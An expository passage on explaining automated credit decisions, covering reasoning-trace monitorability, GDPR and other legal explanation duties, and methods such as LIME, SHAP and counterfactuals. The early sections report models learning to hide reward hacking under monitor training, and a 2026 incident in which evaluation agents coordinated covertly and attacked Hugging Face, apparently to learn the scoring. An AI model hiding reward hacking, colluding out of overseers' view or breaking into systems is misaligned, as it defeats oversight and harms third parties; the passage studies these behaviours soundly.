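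Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage the model to conceal reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task). Baker and colleagues showed this in experiments in 2025, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) recounts.

Developers have a reason to leave reasoning traces untrained. If they reward only the final answer, the model earns no reward for making its trace look good to a monitor, so a bad motive is more likely to appear there in plain words. Developers can then use the trace to find the fault and correct the training that produced it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of oversight promising but possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

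The policy has drawbacks. Untrained traces may contain offensive text or half-formed accusations, which gives companies a reason to hide them from customers. They may also omit an influence without any pressure to do so, as the hint tests showed. And developers can break the policy by accident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a case reported by Anthropic in which training pressure on a model's traces could have made them less monitorable. OpenAI has also disclosed that it accidentally graded the traces of several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A little accidental pressure may therefore do little harm, but outsiders would know about it only if the developer noticed and reported it.

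Some researchers think the right kind of training could help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information:

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | T) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace T. If a lending model approves half of all applications, H(Y) is 1 bit. A trace that always makes the decision obvious removes the whole bit, and one that fits either decision equally well removes none. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models the researchers tried it on. The traces of all three had become less monitorable, and one of the models had been trained against a monitor.

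This is encouraging, but a trace can contain information about an output without containing information about its cause. A trace consisting only of "I will refuse this application" would score the full bit but omit the postcode. The bank would need to see better results in detecting the influence it cares about, not only a closer match between trace and decision.

### Reading the traces after an incident

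Investigators use recorded reasoning differently from monitors because they already know something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

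Such an investigation is easier than screening loans because the base rate is higher. If METR had used the bank's hypothetical reader, with its TPR of 90% and FPR of 5%, to find the agents that took part, the reader would have flagged 630 of the 700 participants and 25 of the other 500 agents. Of those flags, 96% would have been right, compared with 15% for the loan files.

According to Puduppully and colleagues, METR analysed the agents' raw traces and reported that agents coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments, and that one agent explicitly considered, in its trace, sacrificing its own success to benefit the group. Messages and commands can confirm the coordination even if the traces are unreliable. The evidence that an agent considered self-sacrifice is weaker because it consists mainly of what that agent wrote.

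METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The traces are good evidence that the agents wrote about this aim as they worked, but they don't establish that it caused the attack. Puduppully and colleagues object to reading such traces as records of how a model reached its decisions. Even if the stated aim was real, the agents might have wanted the information to find out what the task required, or to get a high score without doing the task.

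An experiment could help narrow down the cause, much as changing the postcode on a loan file could. The developer could rerun the agents in a sealed copy of the environment and tell half of them at the start how it would score their work. If those agents attacked much less often than the others, curiosity about the scoring was probably a cause. If they attacked just as often, the investigators would have to look for another motive, even if the traces often mentioned the scoring.

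After a complaint about a loan decision, the bank's investigator could use a trace in the same way, as a source of explanations to test. If the trace mentioned €1,350 in monthly debt payments, the investigator would be led to the outdated car loan and could rerun the file without it to see whether it affected the decision. But to work from raw traces, as METR did, the bank would need a contract that requires the host to keep them and give an investigator access when an applicant disputes a decision.

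## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

The applicant has no say in the bank's contract with the host. What they can find out about the refusal depends on the law, and lawmakers have required explanations for several purposes.

### What an explanation is for

In the disputed refusal, the old car loan had raised the applicant's debt payments to €1,350 a month. That was 45% of their income, above the bank's limit of 40%, but the letter mentions only high existing debt. If the applicant just wants to understand the refusal, adding the two percentages to the letter would probably be enough. To contest it, they also need to know how the bank calculated the 45%, and to know this before the complaint deadline. To correct the data, they need the car loan entry and the name of the credit agency that supplied it, but not the bank's limit. If they accept the decision but want a different outcome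 next time, they need to know that payments of €1,200 a month would have been low enough. A regulator checking whether the bank is acting lawfully can learn little from one letter, because detecting discrimination usually requires comparing many applicants.

An explanation that serves one of these purposes can work against another. If the bank told the applicant to cut their payments by €150 a month, the advice would follow from the bank's figures. But the applicant might then spend their savings paying off a credit card when they only needed to get an old entry deleted.

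A general account of how a system works also differs from the reasons for one decision. The bank could publish a single general description, explaining that software uses a credit report to compare each applicant's debts with their income and that a clerk approves the result. That might satisfy a regulator or help someone decide whether to apply. The reasons for refusing this applicant must include the applicant's own figures, so the bank can give those reasons only if it kept a record of the case.

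The main legal duties differ on this point, and on who has to do the explaining:

| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | A person subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | May 2018 |
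| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The deployer of a high-risk system | A person harmed by a decision based on the system's output, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The lender | A refused applicant | The main specific reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | In force |
| Automated decision rules (California) | The business using the technology | Consumers, before use and again on request | The purpose, the logic and the outcome for that person | 1 January 2027 |
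| Privacy Act (Australia) | The organisation using the software | Anyone who reads its privacy policy | The kinds of data and decisions involved | 10 December 2026 |

### The GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that EU data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban that binds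 companies even if nobody invokes it.

Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant the reasons for one decision or only a general account, partly because the GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision" only in its preamble, which isn't binding. The EU's highest court took up the question in a case about a mobile phone contract.

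### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that CK was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more than it already had. It had said that its score gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019, an Austrian court found that this explanation broke the law.

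CK then asked Vienna's city council, the enforcing authority, to enforce the judgment. The council refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new since the judgment. CK challenged the refusal, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's own, so that CK could check the information.

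There was reason to want a check, because the operator had rejected CK as unable to afford €10 a month, but the information CK received, including a score, indicated very good credit standing.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result, in a way that let CK understand which personal data it had used. The Court of Justice described this as a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in the person's case.

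Neither the algorithm nor a description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision to make good use of their right to contest it. In the loan case, the bank could hand over all the model's weights and every multiplication it performed, and the applicant would be no closer to finding the car loan. The court added that a company must explain its system even if the system is complex. It suggested that, for a credit profile, a company might comply by telling the person how much different data would have changed the result.

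The court required less than the expert wanted. It did not adopt the expert's list, and it treated checking one's personal data for errors as a separate right under Article 15. The judgment requires a true explanation but does not give the person the means to check that it is true. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the explanation contradicted the refusal. CK would probably have had no reason to doubt a plausible but false explanation that matched the outcome.

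The court rejected a blanket exemption for trade secrets. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's data. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the court held that the GDPR rules out such a law. The bank therefore can't refuse to explain its decision to the loan applicant just by calling its lending model confidential. But a supplier might hold the secret instead, and if it refuses to share it, the bank has nothing to show the court.

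Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court relied on the ruling to order a credit agency to supply a compliant explanation within four weeks.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision isn't fully automated. A person can ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation if the deployer based a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. In the loan case, the bank must provide the explanation, even though the host or the software supplier may know much more about why the system recommended refusal.

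The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including assessing people's creditworthiness, except for managing critical infrastructure such as power supplies. Software for detecting financial fraud falls outside the credit category. Other EU or national law can restrict the right, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent. An applicant with a full right to an explanation under the GDPR would therefore use the GDPR instead.

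The right's start date is less clear. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as logging, to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and seems to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed chapter, so a bank could argue that the article does not yet apply to any system. An applicant relying on Article 86 alone in 2026 would be taking a risk.

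### The United States and Australia

In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit long predates current AI systems. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the required score is not specific enough. The same rules apply whether a person or a program made the decision.

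The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in 2022 that an algorithm's complexity was no excuse for failing to give reasons. In 2023, it added that lenders could not simply pick the closest reason from the official sample form if it wasn't the real one. The agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the statute and the regulation themselves require lenders to give reasons. A November 2025 proposal to narrow Regulation B concerned its rules on discrimination, not the notice of reasons.

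A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would be more useful to an applicant whose credit report lists an outdated car loan. If a lender refuses credit partly because of a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant then has 60 days to ask for a free copy and can dispute any errors in it.

California's rules require a business to give notice before it uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending. Consumers can then ask how the technology processed their data and what the outcome was, and in many cases they can opt out. The business may withhold trade secrets when it answers. According to Rijo, California's privacy regulator finalised the rules in July 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027. Although the rules cover lending, the underlying privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial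 privacy law already covers. This includes much of what a bank collects for a consumer loan, so a Californian in our applicant's position would often have to rely on the federal duties instead.

Australia's new duty, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, requires organisations to describe their automated decisions only in general terms. If an organisation covered by the Privacy Act uses software to make decisions that could significantly affect people, its privacy policy must state the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information used. The duty also covers software that does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision made by a person, so the bank could not avoid it by having a clerk make the final decision. But a refused applicant would learn from the policy only that the bank uses software and income data in lending.

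### A clerk who approves everything

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the loan case, a clerk approves every refusal. If that approval means the decision is no longer solely automated, the applicant loses the protection of Article 22 and probably the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

The bank can reasonably argue that the decision is human, because the clerk has the file on screen and the authority to reject the recommendation. If the model is good, a careful clerk will nearly always agree with it, so agreement isn't evidence of inattention. The law also has to be predictable. A bank can't easily run a lending business if whether a refusal counts as automated depends on how alert the clerk was that day.

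The opposing argument is that any company could escape Article 22 by paying someone to press a button. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". The Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. According to Rijo, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A clerk who follows every recommendation relies on the model about as strongly as possible.

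Regulators have tried to define what a meaningful review involves. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority argued that reviewers need real authority to overrule the system and must use it when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. California's rules are more detailed about the reviewer's work, requiring the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves a refusal nine seconds after it appears is very unlikely to have done that analysis.

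The approval rate alone can't show whether the clerk is reviewing carefully. Suppose the clerk has approved 400 recommendations in a row. If one recommendation in 50 contains a mistake that a careful reader would catch, the chance that a careful clerk would approve all 400 is 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. If only one in 2,000 does, the chance is about 82%. An investigator therefore needs to know how often the model makes such mistakes, or needs other evidence, such as the time spent on each file. The bank could also add a few test files with obvious mistakes and count how many the clerk catches.

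Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, points out that human review has two roles in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also carry it out to comply. The bank shouldn't be able to use a token review for both purposes. If the clerk's approval involved no real judgement, sending a complaint back to the same clerk for another nine seconds would not give the applicant the human intervention the GDPR requires.

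The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the regulator concluded many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The sample is small, and this conclusion is the ICO's judgement rather than a count.

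### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. The authority found that no human was involved in the decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

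The case covered events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch authority, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention" in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026). The case therefore offers little guidance on systems where a person approves every automated decision. Uber disputes the decision and told Reuters that its policies include human review and ways for drivers to challenge decisions (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026).

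Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed. Large data protection fines don't always survive in court. PPC Land mentions that a Rome court annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI in 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, and that a Luxembourg court sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator.

### The British parliamentary report

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Companies there may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. Seven months later, a committee of both Houses of Parliament concluded that British law did not protect people well enough from harm caused by AI.

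The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. The bank in the loan case is in this position. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that people often can't challenge decisions effectively because they know too little about how organisations use AI to make them. It also states that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement, which applies to the clerk.

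The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a single regulator. Organisations whose AI systems significantly affect people would have to disclose that they use AI and give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for" (report quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). A general account would satisfy that wording. For example, a bank could explain fully that it uses AI to assess whether people can afford loans without telling an applicant why it refused their loan.

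The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### What a lawful letter can leave out

Critics of explanation duties can point to letters that comply with the law but are useless to the recipient. Regulation B's sample form includes the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income". Under the official commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bank's letter, which cites high existing debt, would probably comply with the law in the United States if debt was the real reason, but it would not alert the applicant to the car loan. Even a European letter stating that lower payments would have changed the result could leave the applicant unaware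 that the bank had counted a debt they no longer owed.

The case for these duties is that the letter is only the first step in a challenge. An applicant who is given a reason knows where to look. An American whose letter cites excessive obligations can order the credit report and find the old loan there. A European can ask the bank for a copy of their personal data under Article 15, whether or not the decision was automated, and have errors corrected. Giving a reason also commits the bank to a position that a court can compare with the bank's records. CK's case got as far as it did because the agency's explanation didn't fit the facts.

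The defence is weaker for people who lack CK's persistence. CK won a case in Austria in 2019 over a phone contract worth €10 a month and was still trying to enforce the judgment in 2025. The French drivers did better by complaining together through a human rights association, but the fine came in 2026, after they first complained in 2020, and it doesn't replace the income they lost.

The bank could spare the applicant most of this by listing in the letter each debt it counted. The applicant would recognise the car loan at once and could send proof that they had paid it off. The Court of Justice requires that people be able to understand which of their data a company used, which arguably already calls for such a list, but Regulation B does not require one.

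## Whether explanations are accurate and useful

The law can require the bank to give reasons, but someone first has to find out what those reasons were. If the lending model were a short list of rules, the bank could read them. A language model is far too large to read this way, so the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that the model itself or a separate method produces afterwards.

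An explanation has fidelity if it matches what the model did. It is stable if trivial changes to the file, or a second run of the method, barely change it, and comprehensible if the applicant can understand it. None of these properties establishes justification, which here means that the decision was right. Suppose the letter had told the applicant that debt payments of 45% of income exceeded the bank's limit of 40%. If the model did apply that limit, the explanation is faithful, and it is also stable and comprehensible. The refusal was still a mistake, because the 45% included the old car loan.

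### Models simple enough to read

A readable model is one whose whole procedure a person can follow, such as a small decision tree. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, trained a tree on the German Credit dataset, which labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. The tree applies at most three tests to each applicant. It rejected one applicant because of a low code for the state of their current account and a loan term of more than 31.5 months. This rule is the model's actual computation, so no separate method is needed to explain the rejection. But the rejection was wrong, because the dataset lists this applicant as a good risk.

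The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues from the weaknesses of post-hoc methods that high-stakes decisions should use only readable models. The main objection is that readable models can be less accurate. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared several models on a public set of 32,581 consumer loans. Their readable model was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. They compared it with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and with an ensemble of five models whose outputs a small neural network merges. On 6,517 test loans, the errors were:

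| Model | Defaults missed (of 1,422) | Good applicants flagged as likely defaulters (of 5,095) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 473 | 570 |
| Random forest | 370 | 44 |
| Ensemble | 364 | 40 |

A lender using the readable model would have rejected 530 more good applicants than one using the ensemble, so applicants would bear much of the harm from choosing a readable model. The table also gives little reason to use an extremely complex model, since the ensemble performs only slightly better than the random forest, though people couldn't read the random forest either.

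The accuracy gap between readable and more complex models depends on the data. On German Credit, the three-question tree classified 73% of test applicants correctly, against 68% for a tree that Freiesleben and colleagues let grow without limit. Neither result is impressive, because 70% of the applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would be correct about 70% of the time. The researchers included the larger tree as an example of a model that had learned its training data too closely, so the comparison doesn't show that readable models are usually more accurate.

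A bank would have to measure the gap on its own loans. It could also use the language model only to extract figures from the documents, then decide with a readable rule, such as the 40% limit. The language model might still misread a payslip, but a clerk can check an extracted income against the payslip much more easily than they can check a recommendation.

### LIME

Other methods leave the model as it is and test how its output changes when the input changes. Researchers developed them mostly for models that take a table of numbers. The bank could apply them to a language model by altering entries in the loan file and running each version several times to average out randomness in the output.

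LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple formula. The software makes many altered copies of the file and gets the model's output f(z) for each copy z. It then fits a linear formula, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, by choosing the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

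Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the original file, and π(z) gives more weight to copies closer to x, with σ setting how quickly that weight falls with distance. LIME usually also limits how many features the formula can use, to keep it short.

The fitted weights are the explanation. A negative weight on debt payments is a claim that, for files like this one, higher payments lower the score. How well the formula matches the model depends on what counts as "like this one". Suppose the model only approves or refuses, and it approves this applicant if payments are €1,200 a month or less. If LIME tests payments between €1,300 and €1,400, the model refuses every copy and debt gets a weight of zero. With a range of €900 to €1,800, the model approves some copies and debt gets a clearly negative weight. The zero is accurate for the narrow range, but an applicant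 would probably take it to mean that debt didn't matter.

### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it together. In this case the players are the features, and the "payoff" is the difference between the applicant's score and the expected score of an applicant about whom nothing is known. The contribution of feature i is:

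φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, including the empty set. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the expected score given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the expected score when feature i is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

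Suppose the lending model gives each application a score from 0 to 1, based only on income and debt:

| What is known about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.30 |
| Debt | 0.50 |
| Income and debt | 0.10 |

If income comes first, it moves the score from 0.60 to 0.30. If it comes second, it moves the score from 0.50 to 0.10. The two orders count equally, so:

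φ(income) = ½(0.30 − 0.60) + ½(0.10 − 0.50) = −0.35

φ(debt) = ½(0.50 − 0.60) + ½(0.10 − 0.30) = −0.15

The contributions add up to −0.50, the difference between 0.60 and 0.10. A letter based on the contributions would give low income as the main reason.

The figure of 0.60 is a baseline, the average score of a comparison group, in this case all applicants. The bank could instead compare the applicant only with people who have the same income, whose average score is 0.30. Income then contributes 0, because everyone in the group earns the same, and debt contributes −0.20, which lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.10. The letter would now give debt as the only reason for the low score, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both sets of numbers are correct. The first explains why this applicant scored below the average applicant, and the second explains why they scored below people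 with the same income. Readers can't tell which comparison an explanation makes unless it names the group.

The computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly, because each added feature doubles the number of sets. Pratama and Tseng's models used 17 features, which makes 131,072 sets. The software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, which can add error.

### Counterfactual explanations

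A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised the idea in 2017. Software looks for the altered file x′ that is closest to the original file x and gets a different decision:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Under the bank's 40% limit, the model would have approved the applicant if monthly debt payments had been €1,200 instead of €1,350 (11% lower), or if income had been €3,375 instead of €3,000 (12.5% higher). If distance is measured by percentage change, the closest counterfactual is the one with lower debt payments, but the Shapley values for the average baseline gave income more than twice as much weight as debt.

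These results are consistent because Shapley values divide up the distance between the applicant and a comparison group, while a counterfactual measures the distance to the bank's cut-off. Someone who wants a loan next year can act on "reduce your payments by €150" but can do little with a Shapley value of −0.35. However, the counterfactual depends on how the software measures distance, and Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that researchers dispute whether a sensible measure of similarity exists. ALpoorly designed search could also return a change the applicant can't make, such as being ten years older.

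### How much the methods disagree

Studies on credit data have found that LIME and SHAP agree better on which features matter than on how much. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME's top ten features on German Credit included only six of the ten that several versions of SHAP shared. In Pratama and Tseng's study, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Refusal letters usually give only a few main reasons, so these differences among the top features could change what an applicant is told.

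Even if the methods agreed, their explanations could still mislead. An older paper, *Explainable AI needs formal notions* (2024), used "suppressor variables" to show that popular methods can't reliably answer many of the questions people use them for. Suppose the credit agency's debt figures include a random administrative fee, and another column, the suppressor variable, records the fee. A good model subtracts the fee to get the true debt, so an attribution method (one that assigns each feature a share of the result) gives the fee some importance. This accurately describes the model, but a reader might wrongly conclude that people with high fees are worse at repaying loans.

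An explanation can also omit a factor that affected the decision. In Pratama and Tseng's ensemble, the applicant's record of previous default ranked 16th of 17 features because the model relied on a loan grade that, according to the researchers, already reflected that record. A letter based on the ranking would omit the default even though the default had lowered the applicant's grade.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the stability of explanations by sorting ages into bands while keeping the classifier fixed. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the condition, had a large change in their SHAP values without any change in class. The paper proves that, for the version of SHAP it used, banding the ages is equivalent to giving the same model different inputs, so the changed values correctly reflected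 a real difference. An applicant who got a new explanation because the bank had recorded "30–39" instead of 34 would still find the change hard to understand. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the researchers repeated the same calculation.

With so many defensible choices of method, baseline and range, a company can also produce explanations designed to mislead.

### Proving that a decision was wrong

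Researchers often recommend these methods as a way for people to contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues, who work in Munich and Tübingen, argue that the methods can't show that a decision was wrong. They judge decisions by the lender's own standard. The bank wants to lend to people whose chance of repaying, given the facts in their file, is above some threshold. A refusal is wrong by that standard if the true chance is above the threshold and the bank refuses anyway. Their argument has five premises:

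1. To overturn a refusal, the applicant needs evidence that it was wrong in their own case.
2. LIME, counterfactuals and similar methods describe how the model's output changes around the applicant's file, and contain no information about who actually repays.
3. The applicant therefore has to add a rule about how lending should work, for example that similar people should get the same decision or that a higher income should not count against anyone.
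4. If the rule is correct and the explanation conflicts with it, the model is wrong about some file close to the applicant's.
5. That file may belong to someone else, while the applicant's own refusal is correct.

An explanation can expose absurd behaviour in a model without proving that a refusal was wrong. In the researchers' example from German Credit, the larger tree rejected an applicant's request to borrow 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. According to LIME, too, asking for more money helped. The model is clearly flawed, but the mistake might be the hypothetical approval at 1,382 rather than the rejection at 1,344.

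The paper proves premise 4 for each method under stated conditions (LIME's formula, for instance, has to fit the model closely enough) and supports premise 5 with counterexamples. In a slightly adjusted version of one counterexample, a bank should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5, but its model doubles every chance below 0.5. An applicant with a true chance of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused, while a similar applicant with a true chance of 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is wrongly approved.

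Freiesleben and colleagues describe evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One kind is incorrect data, such as the old car loan. Without it, the applicant's payments are €900 a month and the bank's rule approves the application. Another kind is relevant information that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that perform equally well and differ only in defensible or arbitrary choices, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. Then 70 models are wrong if approval is right, and 30 are wrong if refusal is right. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about the applicant, provided the data is accurate. A bank that rents a language model can't retrain it 100 times, so mainly lenders that build their own scoring models could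 realistically produce this evidence.

One reply is that premise 1 demands too much, because an applicant may only need enough evidence to get a person to look again. If loan requests for 1,344 and 1,382 get opposite decisions, a loan officer should want to know why. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that nearby errors can be a starting point for a challenge, but consider them a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. Any cut-off also separates nearly identical applicants, such as those with debt ratios of 39.9% and 40.1%, so opposite decisions for similar applicants can't by themselves discredit either decision.

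Explanations can also help people find proof of an error, even when the explanations don't prove it. For example, an applicant who learns the debt total could trace the error to the old car loan. Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual is an inefficient way to find errors in data. They propose letting people run the model on a limited number of inputs they have altered themselves. The applicant could enter payments of €900 and learn that the model would have approved the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend nearly the same thing, so they disagree with Huang and Grote less about remedies than about how much to expect from explanations.

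A stronger objection is that a decision can be unfair even if the prediction behind it is accurate. If an explanation shows that the model penalises a postcode because its residents belong to a particular ethnic group, an applicant who lives there has a serious complaint whatever their true chance of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical grounds aside. Their argument therefore shows that explanations are poor evidence of inaccurate decisions, but it doesn't address whether they can reveal unfairness.

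Lawyers may also want an explanation to help someone understand a decision, which a counterfactual can do even if it can't show that the decision was wrong. Langenbucher's *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* suggests that counterfactuals might be useful in credit scoring, in line with the Court of Justice's ruling on what lenders must tell people.

### A language model's own account

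The bank could also ask the language model why it recommended refusal. This takes only a prompt, and the answer is easy to read, but the way the model writes it does not guarantee that it gives the actual reasons for the recommendation. The same is true of reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Researchers therefore test whether such explanations help predict what the model does next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, which means using the explanation to predict the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, which means using it to predict the output after someone changes the input. If the model attributes the refusal to the applicant's debt, a reader should expect it to refuse the same file with a different postcode. If it approved that file, the explanation would have misled the reader.

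Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answers about similar people who differed in one or two features, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

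gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

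Much of the gain doesn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced GPT-5 models' explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers reasonably treat the difference as evidence of some self-knowledge, but an outsider's plausible guess is still nearly as informative. In 2025, Mayne and other colleagues had called the counterfactuals that models write about their own decisions unreliable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human readers as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

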